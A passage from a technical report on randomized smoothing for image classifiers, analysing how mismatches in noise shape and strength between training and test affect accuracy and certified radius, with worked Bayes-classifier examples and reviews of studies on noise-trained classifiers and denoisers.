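r^(d−1−j) · exp(−r²/λ²).

With d = 3,072 and j = 3,070, this is r·exp(−r²/λ²). The probability that a sample is longer than r is then exp(−r²/λ²), and the root mean square length is λ. At σ = 0.5, λ is about 27.7. The probability that a sample is shorter than half that length is 1 − exp(−1/4), or about 22%, compared with practically zero for Gaussian noise.

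The table compares this noise with others of the same strength, 0.5.

| Noise at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 | Average length | Standard deviation of the length | Samples shorter than 13.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 27.7 | 0.22 | practically none |
| Gaussian (spherical, j = 0) | 27.7 | 0.35 | practically none |
| Laplace | 27.7 | 0.56 | practically none |
| Spherical, j = 2,972 | 27.6 | 2.0 | practically none |
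| Spherical, j = 3,070 | 24.6 | 12.8 | 22% |

Gaussian noise and the other spherical noises have no preferred direction. Once the length is known, a sample from any of them is equally likely to point anywhere. A spherical sample of length r is therefore practically the same as Gaussian noise of strength r/√d. Smoothing with j = 3,070 amounts to drawing a new Gaussian strength for every copy:

- below 0.25 for 22% of copies
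- between 0.25 and 0.50 for 41%
- between 0.50 and 1.00 for 35%
- above 1.00 for 2%

If a network trained on Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 loses accuracy under this noise, the cause is a mismatch in strength. About 63% of the test copies carry less noise than the network trained on, and 37% carry more. The results of Cohen and colleagues suggest that the stronger copies probably cause most of the loss. In the opposite direction, a network trained with j = 3,070 and tested on Gaussian noise has already trained on copies with noise close to strength 0.5, along with much weaker and stronger ones, but only about 15% of its training copies came within 10% of that strength.

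At j = 2,972 the effect is mild, since about 84% of samples have a length within 10% of the root mean square. How much the effect matters in the cross-noise test depends on which exponents Yang and colleagues used. It cannot explain a penalty for switching between Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, because their lengths all cluster around 27.7.

As a control, rescaling every noise sample to a length of 27.7 would separate the two effects. All the spherical noises would become identical, whatever their j, so any difference between them would have to disappear. Laplace and uniform noise would hardly change, and any penalty that remained for them would have to come from how the noise is distributed over the pixels.

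## What theory says about matched noise

Probability theory supports part of the case for matched noise. Given unlimited data and a network that can learn any rule, training on the test noise gives the highest possible accuracy on individual noisy copies. The result does not cover the vote over those copies. It also compares training noises for a fixed test noise, whereas Yang and colleagues compared test noises for a fixed network.

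### The best rule for noisy copies

Suppose that a share π_c of all images belongs to class c, and that images of this class have density p_c. Adding noise with density q to such an image gives a noisy copy z. The density of these copies is the convolution

(p_c ∗ q)(z) = ∫ p_c(x) q(z − x) dx,

which adds up every way in which an image x of class c and a noise sample z − x can combine to give z. The probability that z came from class c is proportional to π_c · (p_c ∗ q)(z). The Bayes classifier, the rule with the fewest errors, chooses the class for which this product is largest. If all classes are equally common, it chooses the class whose data distribution, blurred by the noise, is highest at z.

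Noise augmentation trains the network toward this rule. The expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's output F_y(z) equals the true probability of label y given z. The label with the highest output is then the one the Bayes classifier predicts.

Now let the test noise have density q′. The single-copy accuracy of a classifier f is

∫ π_f(z) · (p_f(z) ∗ q′)(z) dz,

where f(z) in the subscripts is the label that f gives to z. At each point f collects the term of one class only, so the total is largest when f always picks the class with the largest term. That is the Bayes classifier for q′, which is what ideal training on q′ produces. Ideal training on another noise q produces the Bayes classifier for q, which can tie with it but never beat it. The two tie if both noises put the same class first at practically every point, so a mismatch need not cost anything.

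The argument does not cover limited networks, which might still learn better features from a different noise. It also does not help with choosing a test noise for a network that is already trained. Hase et al. (2024), in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, varied the test noise strength for a CIFAR-10 network trained at noise strength 0.5 and described a trade-off between certified accuracy and radius.

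### What the vote changes

The classifier that is most accurate on single noisy copies can be less accurate than another after the vote, as in this invented example. Each image is a single number. Class A makes up 60% of the images, all equal to 0, and class B makes up the other 40%, all equal to 1. The test noise is Gaussian with strength 2.

The Bayes classifier for Gaussian noise of strength s puts its boundary at 1/2 + s²·ln(0.6/0.4) and labels everything below it A. Stronger training noise moves the boundary to the right, because a noisier observation is weaker evidence, so the classifier leans more toward A, the more common class.

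| Test noise of strength 2 | Trained at strength 2 | Trained at strength 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary | 2.12 | 0.91 |
| Copies of A labelled A | 86% | 67% |
| Copies of B labelled B | 29% | 52% |
| Single-copy accuracy | 62.8% | 61.2% |
| Clean accuracy | 60% | 100% |

The matched classifier is necessarily more accurate on single noisy copies. But it achieves this by misclassifying most copies of B, and with only 29% of them labeled correctly, the majority vote on B is always wrong. The mismatched classifier labels a narrow majority of copies correctly in both classes.

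The mismatched classifier's certificates are poor, though. Its certified radius, which equals the distance to the boundary, is 0.91 for A and only 0.09 for B. With matched training, the radius for A is 2.12. At radius 1.0, certified accuracy is 60% with matched training and 0% with mismatched training.

A similar effect occurs even when two classes are equally common, as Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) prove in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*. In their example, the first class lies at a single point. Most of the second class lies on one side of that point, and a small fraction ε lies far away on the other side. With enough matched noise, the vote gives most of the second class the label of the first, and the gap between the two classes' accuracies reaches 1 − ε. If the data span an interval of length one, this happens at a noise strength of about 0.7, which is within the range that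 developers use.

### An example with many pixels

The next example is about noise shape. The example and its figures are original to this report. One class has the value +a in all d pixels, the other has −a, and both are equally common. Each pixel receives independent noise of strength σ, with a chosen so that a√d/σ = 1. For d = 3,072 and σ = 0.5, a is about 0.009, so a single pixel carries almost no information about the class and the classifier has to combine thousands of them.

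Because the noise is independent across pixels, the Bayes classifier adds up the log ratio of the two classes' densities at each pixel's observed value z.

For Gaussian noise the score is 2az/σ², so the best rule sums the pixels and checks the sign. The sum has mean ±da and standard deviation σ√d. These are equal in size, so the rule is right with probability Φ(1), or 84%. The sum of thousands of independent values is close to Gaussian whatever the noise shape, so the rule is also right 84% of the time under Laplace and uniform noise.

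For Laplace noise, the score is proportional to |z + a| − |z − a|. This grows with z between −a and a and is constant outside that range, so the rule clips every pixel to a tiny range. Nearly all the noisy values lie outside it, so the rule in effect counts positive and negative signs. The accuracy of this rule is about Φ(2σ·q(0)), where q(0) is the density of the noise at zero. It is 92% for Laplace noise, whose sharp peak makes 2σ·q(0) large (1.41), 79% for Gaussian noise (0.80), and 72% for uniform noise (0.58).

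Uniform noise at σ = 0.5 has the same density everywhere between −0.866 and 0.866, so a pixel either rules out one class or gives no information. Values above 0.857 are impossible for the class with −a, and values below −0.857 are impossible for the class with +a. An image has 32 pixels on average that rule out a class, and the chance of having none is about one in 10¹⁴.

Under Gaussian noise, about 250 pixels per image lie outside the ranges of both classes, so both classes have density zero and the rule can't be used to choose between them. A real network would still output something. One plausible repair is to compare the number of pixels that are too high with the number that are too low, which gives 73% under Gaussian noise and 66% under Laplace noise.

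| Single-copy accuracy | Gaussian test noise | Laplace test noise | Uniform test noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best rule for Gaussian noise (sum the pixels) | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Best rule for Laplace noise (count signs) | 79% | 92% | 72% |
| Best rule for uniform noise (find impossible values) | undefined; 73% if repaired | undefined; 66% if repaired | almost 100% |

Dependence on the training noise can be asymmetric. When the test noise changes, the Gaussian rule's score doesn't drop, the Laplace rule's score drops by 13 or 20 percentage points, and the uniform rule breaks down. Gaussian training still isn't the best choice for every test noise. With uniform test noise, the Gaussian rule scores 84%, while the uniform rule is almost perfect. Gaussian noise gives a classifier the least to exploit because, among noises of equal strength, it has the lowest Fisher information, a measure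 of how well one can detect a small shift in the mean.

For each test noise (column), the classifier trained on that noise scores highest, as the Bayes argument requires. The argument does not guarantee that each classifier (row) scores highest on its own training noise, which is the comparison Yang and colleagues reported. For example, suppose that half the pixels get Laplace noise with half the usual scale and the other half get Laplace noise with 1.32 times the usual scale. The overall strength is unchanged, but the density at zero is higher, and the sign-counting rule scores 97%, compared with 92% on its own noise. Theory therefore does not imply that every network in the cross-noise test would do best on its own noise, as they did; this is an empirical finding.

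None of these losses changes the smoothed label, because every defined accuracy in the table is also a vote share and each is above one half. The losses only weaken the certificate. With Gaussian test noise at σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.50 for the Gaussian rule and 0.40 for the Laplace rule, although the smoothed label switches at a distance of about 0.50 under both. With uniform test noise, the certified ℓ1 radius falls from 0.87 under the matched rule to 0.59 under the Gaussian rule.

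Real images differ in their vote shares, so a mismatch can also make the correct label lose its lead on some of them, as it must have in the cross-noise test.

### Why rotating the noise might matter

The pixel example suggests why uniform noise lost its advantage when Yang and colleagues rotated it in the experiments on noise shape. The explanation below is a conjecture.

A rotation that mixes all the coordinates turns each noise value into a weighted sum of 3,072 independent values, with typical weights of about 1/55. By the central limit theorem, the sum is nearly Gaussian. Rotated uniform noise exceeds its original limits about as often as Gaussian noise does, so it no longer has the hard limits that made the class identifiable. A rule that scores pixels separately and adds up the scores can then reach at most about 84% accuracy, whatever the shape of the original noise distribution.

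Rotating the images instead leaves the noise's limits at each pixel unchanged. The class pattern changes from +a everywhere to an irregular mixture of positive and negative values. A rule that uses this mixture could still identify about 26 pixels per image that reveal the class. This would be hard for a convolutional network, because it applies the same small filters everywhere and the pattern no longer has any spatial order. That is consistent with uniform noise keeping a smaller advantage in this variant.

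A fully connected first layer mixes pixels in a similar way, unless a few weights dominate. That would explain why the three noises gave equal clean accuracy in the fully connected network.

However, a network could in principle undo a fixed rotation. One extra layer with 3,072 × 3,072 weights, about 9.4 million, would recover the original noise with its limits intact. A fully connected network could also devote each unit to a single pixel. The Bayes classifier exploits the shape of the noise with or without a rotation, so the conjecture must be about which rules networks learn in training. If the conjecture is right, the assumption that a network can learn any rule fails for rules that depend on the shape of the noise.

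Rotating the noise in small blocks of pixel values would test the conjecture. The sum of a dozen independent uniform values is close to Gaussian, so the advantage of uniform noise should mostly disappear with blocks of about a dozen values. If the advantage persisted until the blocks covered most of the image, the distribution at individual pixels would not explain it.

### When noise training helps and when it hurts

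Pal and Sulam ask the more basic question of whether training on noise helps at all for a given test noise. They consider two classes, 0 and 1, and write h(x) for the probability that input x has label 1. They assume the noise-trained classifier outputs 1 wherever the average of h over the training noise, (h ∗ p_α)(x), is at least one half. They compare its benign risk after smoothing with that of a classifier trained on clean data.

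The answer depends on what they call the interference distance, which measures how far apart the separate regions of class 1 are.

In the first theorem, the regions are balls, and the gaps between them are wider than the reach of either noise. Training with any amount of noise then makes the smoothed classifier worse than training with none. At the edge of a ball, more than half of the surrounding space is outside the ball, so noisy training data move the border inwards, and the smoothed classifier's vote moves it further. A neighbouring region of the same class could offset this, but the noise doesn't reach one. Pal and Sulam extend this result to imperfectly learned classifiers when the gaps are more than twice the reach of the noise.

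According to the second theorem, noise training can help if the regions are close together. In the one-dimensional example behind it, inputs are spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25, and all belong to class 1 except those in a narrow gap around zero. Both noises are uniform, and α and β are their full widths here. The test noise has β = 0.93, so it moves an input by up to 0.465 in either direction.

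When trained on clean data, the classifier outputs 1 on two intervals with a total length of 0.46. Even for an input at zero, only 0.46/0.93, or 49.5%, of the noisy copies fall in these intervals, so the smoothed classifier outputs 0 everywhere. Training with noise of width 0.1 blurs the labels enough to close the gap between the intervals. The classifier then outputs 1 on a single interval of length 0.50, which contains 54% of the noisy copies of an input at zero, and the smoothed classifier outputs 1 everywhere.

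| Width of the gap | Training noise α | Smoothed label | Inputs labelled wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | none | 0 everywhere | 92% |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 1 everywhere | 8% |
| 0.04 | 0.93 (matched) | 0 everywhere | 92% |
| 0.06 | 0.10 | 0 everywhere | 88% |

The third row shows their formula applied to matched noise. The fourth row illustrates their point that the benefit disappears once the gap is wider than half of α, because the centre then keeps its label 0 in training.

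By this calculation, matched noise is as bad as no noise, but the formula is not exact here. Averaging h over the noise gives equal weight to every input near z, whereas the Bayes classifier weights each input by how common it is. The two agree only if inputs are spread evenly over the range the noise covers. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) likewise states that a smoothed prediction can be interpreted as a Bayesian one only if all clean inputs are equally likely beforehand.

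In the example, noise of width 0.93 reaches far beyond the inputs, and the formula treats the empty space there as class 0. The exact Bayes classifier is unaffected by empty space. With matched noise, it outputs 1 everywhere and is wrong on only 8% of inputs, the same as with α = 0.1. The first row has a related weakness, since clean training doesn't determine how a classifier labels points outside the range of its data.

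Pal and Sulam's general conclusion that α = β need not be the best choice still holds. The example with classes at 0 and 1 shows this for the exact Bayes classifier. Training minimises errors on single noisy copies, but the vote is scored on whole images, so the best noise strength for training need not be the best for the vote.

Pal and Sulam also prove an upper bound on the errors that smoothing adds for any two-class problem on a bounded set of inputs. The bound rises with both α and β, but this does not show that training noise is generally harmful, because the errors need not rise with the bound. The bound is also uninformative for images, because it subtracts the typical lengths of the noise from the radius of a ball that fits inside a class region. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the test noise alone has a typical length of 27.7, while the largest ball that fits into the cube of all possible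 images has radius 0.5. The bound on added errors is therefore 100% of images.

Their simulations are more informative. They placed discs of radius 10 at random in a square with sides of 100, kept them at least a set distance apart, and used the discs as class 1. With a minimum distance of 3, no amount of training noise helped at any test noise strength they tried. At smaller minimum distances, some training noise helped once the test noise was strong enough.

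On MNIST and CIFAR-10, some training noise always helped, and Pal and Sulam infer from this that real classes have small interference distances. The evidence is indirect, since they have no efficient way to measure the distance for real data and training noise could help for other reasons. The observation that training noise helps in practice is well supported. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) proposes a certification method meant to work without noise training, but still says that randomized smoothing typically depends on such training for competitive results.

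None of these theorems addresses noise shape. Pal and Sulam take the training and test noise from one family, for example both Gaussian, and vary only the strength. They expect simple extensions could cover two different families. They also require that the noise have no preferred direction and that longer noise vectors have lower probability density. Gaussian noise meets these conditions, but independent Laplace or uniform noise on each pixel does not. Two of the three common shapes therefore fall outside the theory even when the training and test noise match.

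### With a finite training set

Real training uses a limited number of images, and adding fresh noise at every step does not make up for the missing ones. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) study the Bayes classifier with the training set in place of the true distribution. At each point, this classifier adds up the noise densities around the training images of each class and chooses the class with the largest total.

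Gao and colleagues ask which labellings of the training images this rule can reproduce. They prove, as their main theorem, that the rule can reproduce any labelling when the noise is below a critical strength, but fails on at least one when the noise is above it. The proof uses a single image whose label differs from all the others. Its own noise density is highest at that image, but as the noise gets stronger, the other images' densities spread over it and eventually outweigh its own. The rule is a stand-in for the smoothed classifier, so the theorem doesn't describe the classifier's vote.

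The critical strength for CIFAR-10 is probably far above what developers use. If N − 1 other images all lie at distance D, Gaussian noise outweighs the odd label once

σ > D/√(2·ln(N − 1)).

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If colour values have a standard deviation of 0.20, two unrelated images are about 16 apart, which gives a critical strength of about 3.4. A cluster of near-duplicates would lower the critical strength only for the images in that cluster. The theorem therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the fall in clean accuracy that Cohen and colleagues measured as σ rose to 1.00.

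At practical strengths, the noise density around the nearest training image usually outweighs those around all the others, so the ideal rule for the finite training set is close to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image. For Gaussian noise, the closest image is the same whether the network trained at 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00. A network that fitted its noisy training images perfectly would therefore hardly depend on the training strength, and it would probably classify new photographs badly. The strength dependence that Cohen and colleagues measured must then come from the general features that real networks learn because they cannot, or do not, fit the training set this way.

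In Gao and colleagues' experiments on four image datasets, noise training gave some protection against attacks even without a vote, but a vote without noise training was ineffective. When they trained on random labels, stronger noise brought training accuracy closer to test accuracy but also lowered accuracy considerably. This agrees with their theorem, but the estimate above suggests that on CIFAR-10, a network's limited ability to fit noisy copies is at least as likely a cause.

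### Shrinking decision regions

The vote also changes the shape of the decision regions, the parts of image space that receive each label. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that a region inside a ball of radius R disappears from the smoothed classifier once

σ > R·√(c/d),

where c is the number of classes. Once the typical length of the noise, σ√d, is well above R, hardly any copies land in the ball, even for an image at its centre. Regions that extend to infinity within a cone also shrink, by an amount proportional to σ. For CIFAR-10, this applies to any cone whose sides make an angle of less than about 83 degrees with its axis. A region with a flat boundary, which corresponds to 90 degrees and two classes, doesn't shrink.

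All images with pixel values from 0 to 1 lie within a ball of radius √d/2 around mid-grey. For certification, c is effectively 2, so a class region confined to this ball can have no certified images once σ exceeds about 0.71, whatever the number of pixels. But Cohen and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.00, so the regions of their noise-trained networks must extend well beyond the space of possible images, to where the noisy copies are.

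Uneven shrinking hurts some classes more than others. The table gives accuracies for individual CIFAR-10 classes after smoothing, from Mohapatra and colleagues.

| Test noise σ | Trained without noise: worst class | Median class | Best class | Trained with matched noise: worst class | Best class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 0% | 15% | 100% | 68% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 55% | 89% |
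| 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 98% | 42% | 82% |
| 1.00 | no figure | no figure | no figure | 21% | 73% |

At σ = 0.50, the network trained without noise gets almost every image in one class right and every image in at least three quarters of the classes wrong. This supports the suspicion that a network trained without noise, such as the one Salman and colleagues smoothed, gives nearly every noisy image the same label.

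Matched training repairs most of this damage, but the gap between the best and worst class grows from about 26 percentage points at σ = 0.12 to 52 at σ = 1.00. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that noise training enlarges the regions of compact classes, which partly offsets the shrinking caused by the vote. They add that at high noise levels the enlargement can go too far, so that compact classes take space from the others. Their data are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that some classes are harder to recognise under heavy noise. At σ = 1.00 the worst class was cats and the best was ships, and even the Bayes classifier might be less accurate on cats.

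Mohapatra and colleagues also tried to improve training by averaging the loss over several noisy copies of each image at every step. At σ = 0.50, using ten copies instead of one raised the accuracy of the worst class from 46% to 51%, but using fifty reduced it to zero. They suspect a fundamental problem with noise augmentation. However, adding copies only makes the estimate of the same expected loss more precise, so the collapse to zero looks more like a failed training run than a property of the matched objective.

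They recommend fitting the training noise to the geometry of the data. If the enlargement from training and the shrinking from the vote vary by class, no single ratio of training noise strength to test noise strength can balance them for every class.

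## Evidence from noisy-image classifiers and image denoisers

Researchers outside randomized smoothing also often train networks on one noise and test them on another. Some train classifiers on noisy photographs and test them on single noisy photographs, without the vote or certificate of randomized smoothing. Others train denoisers, which output the restored photograph. If training, rather than the vote, causes reliance on the training noise, that reliance should appear in both kinds of study. It does appear in both, but unevenly. Networks trained on Gaussian noise often still work on other noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, but they can fail when the noise changes in strength or has a very different structure.

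### Two noises that look alike to people

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a separate classifier for each of several distortions. Each classifier was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained from scratch on about a fifth of ImageNet, with the images sorted into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. Chance accuracy was 6.25%.

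Two of the distortions were types of noise. Uniform noise added a random value between −w and w to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turned a random share of the pixels pure black or pure white. Before adding either noise, Geirhos and colleagues converted the photograph to greyscale and reduced its contrast to 30%. They varied the amount of noise during training and tested at an intermediate level.

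The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, though people find the two noises much alike, at least in an informal comparison. Geirhos and colleagues also trained two networks on many distortions at once, leaving one of the two noises out of each network's training. These networks reached 11% to 14% accuracy on the missing noise, compared with more than 70% for a network that had trained on it.

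Noise strength alone probably doesn't explain the failure. The contrast reduction squeezes all pixel values into the range from 0.35 to 0.65, so turning a pixel black or white moves it by about 0.5. Doing this to a share p of the pixels gives a noise strength of about 0.5√p, which is 0.16 for the mildest salt-and-pepper noise in training and 0.49 for the strongest. Uniform noise reached about 0.40 in training after pixel values were clipped to between 0 and 1, so the two ranges of strength overlap considerably.

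Different rules suit the two types of noise. At 30% contrast, no pixel in the original image is pure black or white, so a network could handle salt-and-pepper noise by discarding every pure black or white pixel and using the rest. Moderate uniform noise makes nearly every pixel wrong but none pure black or white, so the same rule would discard nothing. This rule resembles the one in the many-pixel example that looks for impossible values. Geirhos and colleagues measured only the networks' answers, so it is unknown whether the networks learned anything like it.

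These accuracies are measured on one noisy copy of each image, and a vote over many copies could change them. With 16 classes, the correct label can win with 14% of the votes if the other labels split the rest evenly. But certification requires more than half the votes, and if the correct label's average share is 14%, at most 28% of the images can meet that requirement. An even split is also unlikely. A ResNet-152 trained only on ordinary photographs labelled almost every picture with strong uniform noise "bottle", and when Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, the network assigned most noisy images to one class.

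### Gaussian training that carries over

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on batches in which half the images were clean and half had added Gaussian noise. They tuned the noise strength, and 0.5 worked best.

The test used ImageNet-C, a standard set of ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. Three of the corruptions are types of noise: Gaussian, shot (which depends on brightness) and impulse (which resembles salt-and-pepper noise). The other twelve include blur, weather and compression.

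| Further training | Gaussian noise | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Other 12 corruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29% | 27% | 24% | 42% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 58% | 59% | 57% | 47% |
| Gaussian, the five strengths in the test | 67% | 65% | 64% | 45% |
| Speckle noise | 55% | 58% | 49% | 45% |
| Adversarial noise | 65% | 66% | 64% | 48% |

Speckle noise is proportional to each pixel's brightness. A second network generates adversarial noise and keeps adjusting the distribution of the noise at individual pixels to make the classifier fail. Rusak and colleagues scaled this noise to match the size of Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5.

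Training on Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 raised accuracy by 29 percentage points on Gaussian noise and by 32 and 33 points on the two noise types the network had not trained on. It lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.2 points.

On Gaussian test noise, the network trained on Gaussian noise at exactly the tested strengths did best, which supports matched training when the test noise is fixed. But the network trained on adversarial noise was only two points behind, while the one trained on Gaussian noise at the single strength 0.5 was nine points behind. In this experiment, matching the strength of the noise mattered more than matching its shape. The comparison is imperfect because the network that generates the adversarial noise starts out producing Gaussian noise, so the classifier trains on some of it.

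Rusak and colleagues concluded that a single well-chosen noise strength is enough. This holds for the twelve non-noise corruptions, where training with the five strengths did slightly worse, but that training gained between six and nine points on the noise corruptions. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) describes a training method that varies the strength because networks can memorise a fixed strength and then generalise poorly to other noise.

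In a second measurement, closer to the cross-noise test of Yang and colleagues, Rusak and colleagues increased the noise on each test picture until the network mislabelled it. The table gives their median results, converted to the root mean square change per colour value.

| Further training | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Adversarial noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
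| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The network trained on Gaussian noise tolerated uniform noise just as well. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that every network did best on the noise it was trained on.

Both results can be right, because the networks have different first layers. Each first-layer filter in a ResNet-50 adds up 147 values (7 by 7 pixels in three colours), compared with 27 in the Wide ResNet that Yang and colleagues used, so its output depends less on the shape of the noise. In the many-pixel example, the rule for Gaussian noise was also the only one whose accuracy did not depend on the shape of the test noise. If networks behave the same way, one trained on uniform noise should lose more accuracy on Gaussian noise than one trained on Gaussian noise loses on uniform noise. Rusak and colleagues did not train a network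 on uniform noise alone, so they did not test this prediction.

The shape of the noise still mattered in the last column. The Gaussian-trained network failed at less than half the noise strength when the noise was adversarial than when it was one of the other two types. But the untrained network had the same weakness, and Gaussian training roughly doubled the tolerance for all three noises.

In the bottom row, the network trained on adversarial noise did better on Gaussian noise (0.35) than the one trained on Gaussian noise of equal strength (0.19). This is a real example of a pattern that the earlier table illustrated with invented accuracies.

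### Why the two studies disagree

Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference to the "vastly higher noise severities" that Geirhos and colleagues used. The noise levels support this explanation. Uniform noise with w = 0.35 has a strength of 0.20, but on a picture with 30% contrast it hides about as much as noise of strength 0.67 does on a picture with full contrast. Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a strength of at most 0.38. Smoothing at σ = 0.5 falls between 0.38 and 0.67.

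The studies also used different measures. Rusak and colleagues mostly asked how much noise training gains over no noise training, while Geirhos and colleagues asked how far a mismatched network falls short of a matched one. The same result can look good on the first measure and bad on the second. On Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, the speckle-trained network scored 55%, which is 26 points above the network trained without noise and 12 points below the best matched one, so it recovered about two thirds of the possible gain. In the experiment that left a noise out of training, the networks recovered at most an eighth of the distance from chance to the accuracy of matched training. The choice of measure therefore explains part of the disagreement, but a large difference remains when the same measure is applied to both studies.

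Differences in the training procedure may explain some of it. Rusak and colleagues started from a good classifier and kept half of each batch clean, and they got worse results when they trained from scratch. They also compared their method with that of Ford and colleagues, who had trained an Inception-v3 network from scratch on Gaussian noise of varying strength. That training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise itself only from 36.6% to 40.3%. When Rusak and colleagues applied their own procedure to the same architecture, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 60.8%. Poor results on a new noise can therefore mean that the noise training had little effect on any noise. This doesn't explain the results of Geirhos and colleagues, whose networks did very well on the noise they were trained with.

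The choice of noises also matters, but the evidence is mixed on whether clipping noisy values to the range from 0 to 1 explains why. Rusak and colleagues clipped their noisy images. At σ = 0.5, this turns at least 32% of colour values into exact zeros or ones, so their Gaussian training already included something like impulse noise. That could explain why the network handled impulse noise well. But in the other study, clipping had the same effect on 44% of the pixels under the strongest uniform noise, and the network trained on that noise still failed on salt-and-pepper noise. No experiment varied the noise pair, the strength and the training procedure separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

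### What an ideal denoiser has to know

A denoiser receives a noisy picture y = x + δ and estimates the original x. Training usually minimises the squared error. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is E[x|y], the average of all originals that could have produced y, weighted by their probability. For Gaussian noise, it has a compact form, which Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, gives as

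E[x|y] = y + σ²∇log p(y),

where p is the density of noisy pictures. The gradient ∇log p(y) points in the direction in which noisy pictures become more common most quickly, so the ideal denoiser moves y in that direction.

To derive the formula, let p₀ be the density of original pictures and φ the density of the noise, so that p(y) = ∫ p₀(x) φ(y − x) dx. For Gaussian noise, the gradient of φ(y − x) with respect to y is φ(y − x)(x − y)/σ². Differentiating under the integral therefore gives ∇p(y) = p(y)(E[x|y] − y)/σ². Dividing by p(y) and rearranging gives the formula.

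Noise strength enters twice. It appears openly as σ², and it also affects p, because stronger noise spreads the noisy pictures more widely.

A single pixel shows what a wrong strength costs. Suppose original values follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation 0.20. The formula then reduces to

E[x|y] = m + k(y − m), with k = 0.20²/(0.20² + σ²).

The ideal denoiser keeps 39% of the deviation from the mean at σ = 0.25 and 14% at σ = 0.50. The table gives the root mean square error of each denoiser at each noise strength.

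| | Test noise 0.25 | Test noise 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denoiser for strength 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.230 |
| Denoiser for strength 0.50 | 0.176 | 0.186 |
| Always output the mean | 0.200 | 0.200 |

If the noise is stronger than expected, the denoiser does worse than one that ignores the pixel, whereas if the noise is weaker, it loses some accuracy but remains useful. Overestimating the noise is therefore the safer error here, as it seemed to be when Cohen and colleagues varied the strength of the noise used to train classifiers.

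The formula depends on a special property of Gaussian noise, which is that the gradient of its density is proportional to x − y. For Laplace noise, the slope at a pixel depends only on the sign of x − y. The gradient of log p then shows whether the original value is more likely to be above or below the observed one, but not how far away it is. Uniform noise has a flat density with a cliff at each end, so the gradient reflects only those originals that lie exactly at the limits. The ideal denoiser is still E[x|y] in both cases, but it has to come from the general expression

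E[x|y] = ∫ x p₀(x) q(y − x) dx / ∫ p₀(x) q(y − x) dx,

where q is the density of the noise.

The results can differ considerably. Suppose a pixel is originally 0 or 1 with equal probability and the noise strength is 0.5. The best estimates of its original value are then as follows.

| Observed value | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise | Uniform noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
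| −0.1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0 |

Under uniform noise, an observed value of 0.3 gives no information about the clean value, while −0.1 determines it. Under Laplace noise, −0.8 is no better evidence than −0.1. A denoiser that has learned the estimates in one column therefore uses the wrong estimates for the others. However, real denoisers also combine many neighbouring pixels, which makes the shape of the noise distribution less important.

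### Denoisers at unfamiliar strengths

The strength of the noise is often unknown, so a denoiser has to estimate it from the image. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, trained four kinds of convolutional denoiser on Gaussian noise from a limited range of strengths. All four worked well within that range but failed badly outside it.

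They traced the failure to additive constants. A convolutional network alternates between weighted sums, to which it adds learned constants called biases, and a step that sets negative signals to zero. For any particular picture y, the whole network therefore amounts to

f(y) = Ay + b,

where the matrix A and the vector b depend on which signals the network has set to zero. Within the range of training strengths, b was small and Ay did almost all the work. Beyond the range, b grew rapidly, and the network removed much less noise than the picture contained.

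Mohan and colleagues then trained the same architectures without additive constants (bias-free). These networks matched the originals within the training range and still worked on noise more than ten times as strong as any in training. In one example, both kinds of network were trained on noise of strength up to 10 on the 0 to 255 scale (0.04 on the 0 to 1 scale) and tested at strength 90 (0.35). The ordinary network left the picture badly degraded, while the bias-free one restored it about as well as the best denoisers of the time.

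Without constants, the network satisfies f(αy) = αf(y) for any positive α, so if it can clean a picture, it can equally clean a brighter or darker copy with the noise scaled by the same factor. Cleaning a photograph with noise of strength 0.35 is therefore equivalent to cleaning one with a ninth of the contrast and noise of strength 0.04, which is within the training range. To handle the stronger noise, the network only has to handle fainter pictures, and ordinary photographs contain many faint patches, such as skies and walls. This may be why the method works so well, but scaling cannot be the whole explanation, because it leaves the ratio of picture to noise unchanged. Mohan and colleagues say that their observations do not fully explain the method's success.

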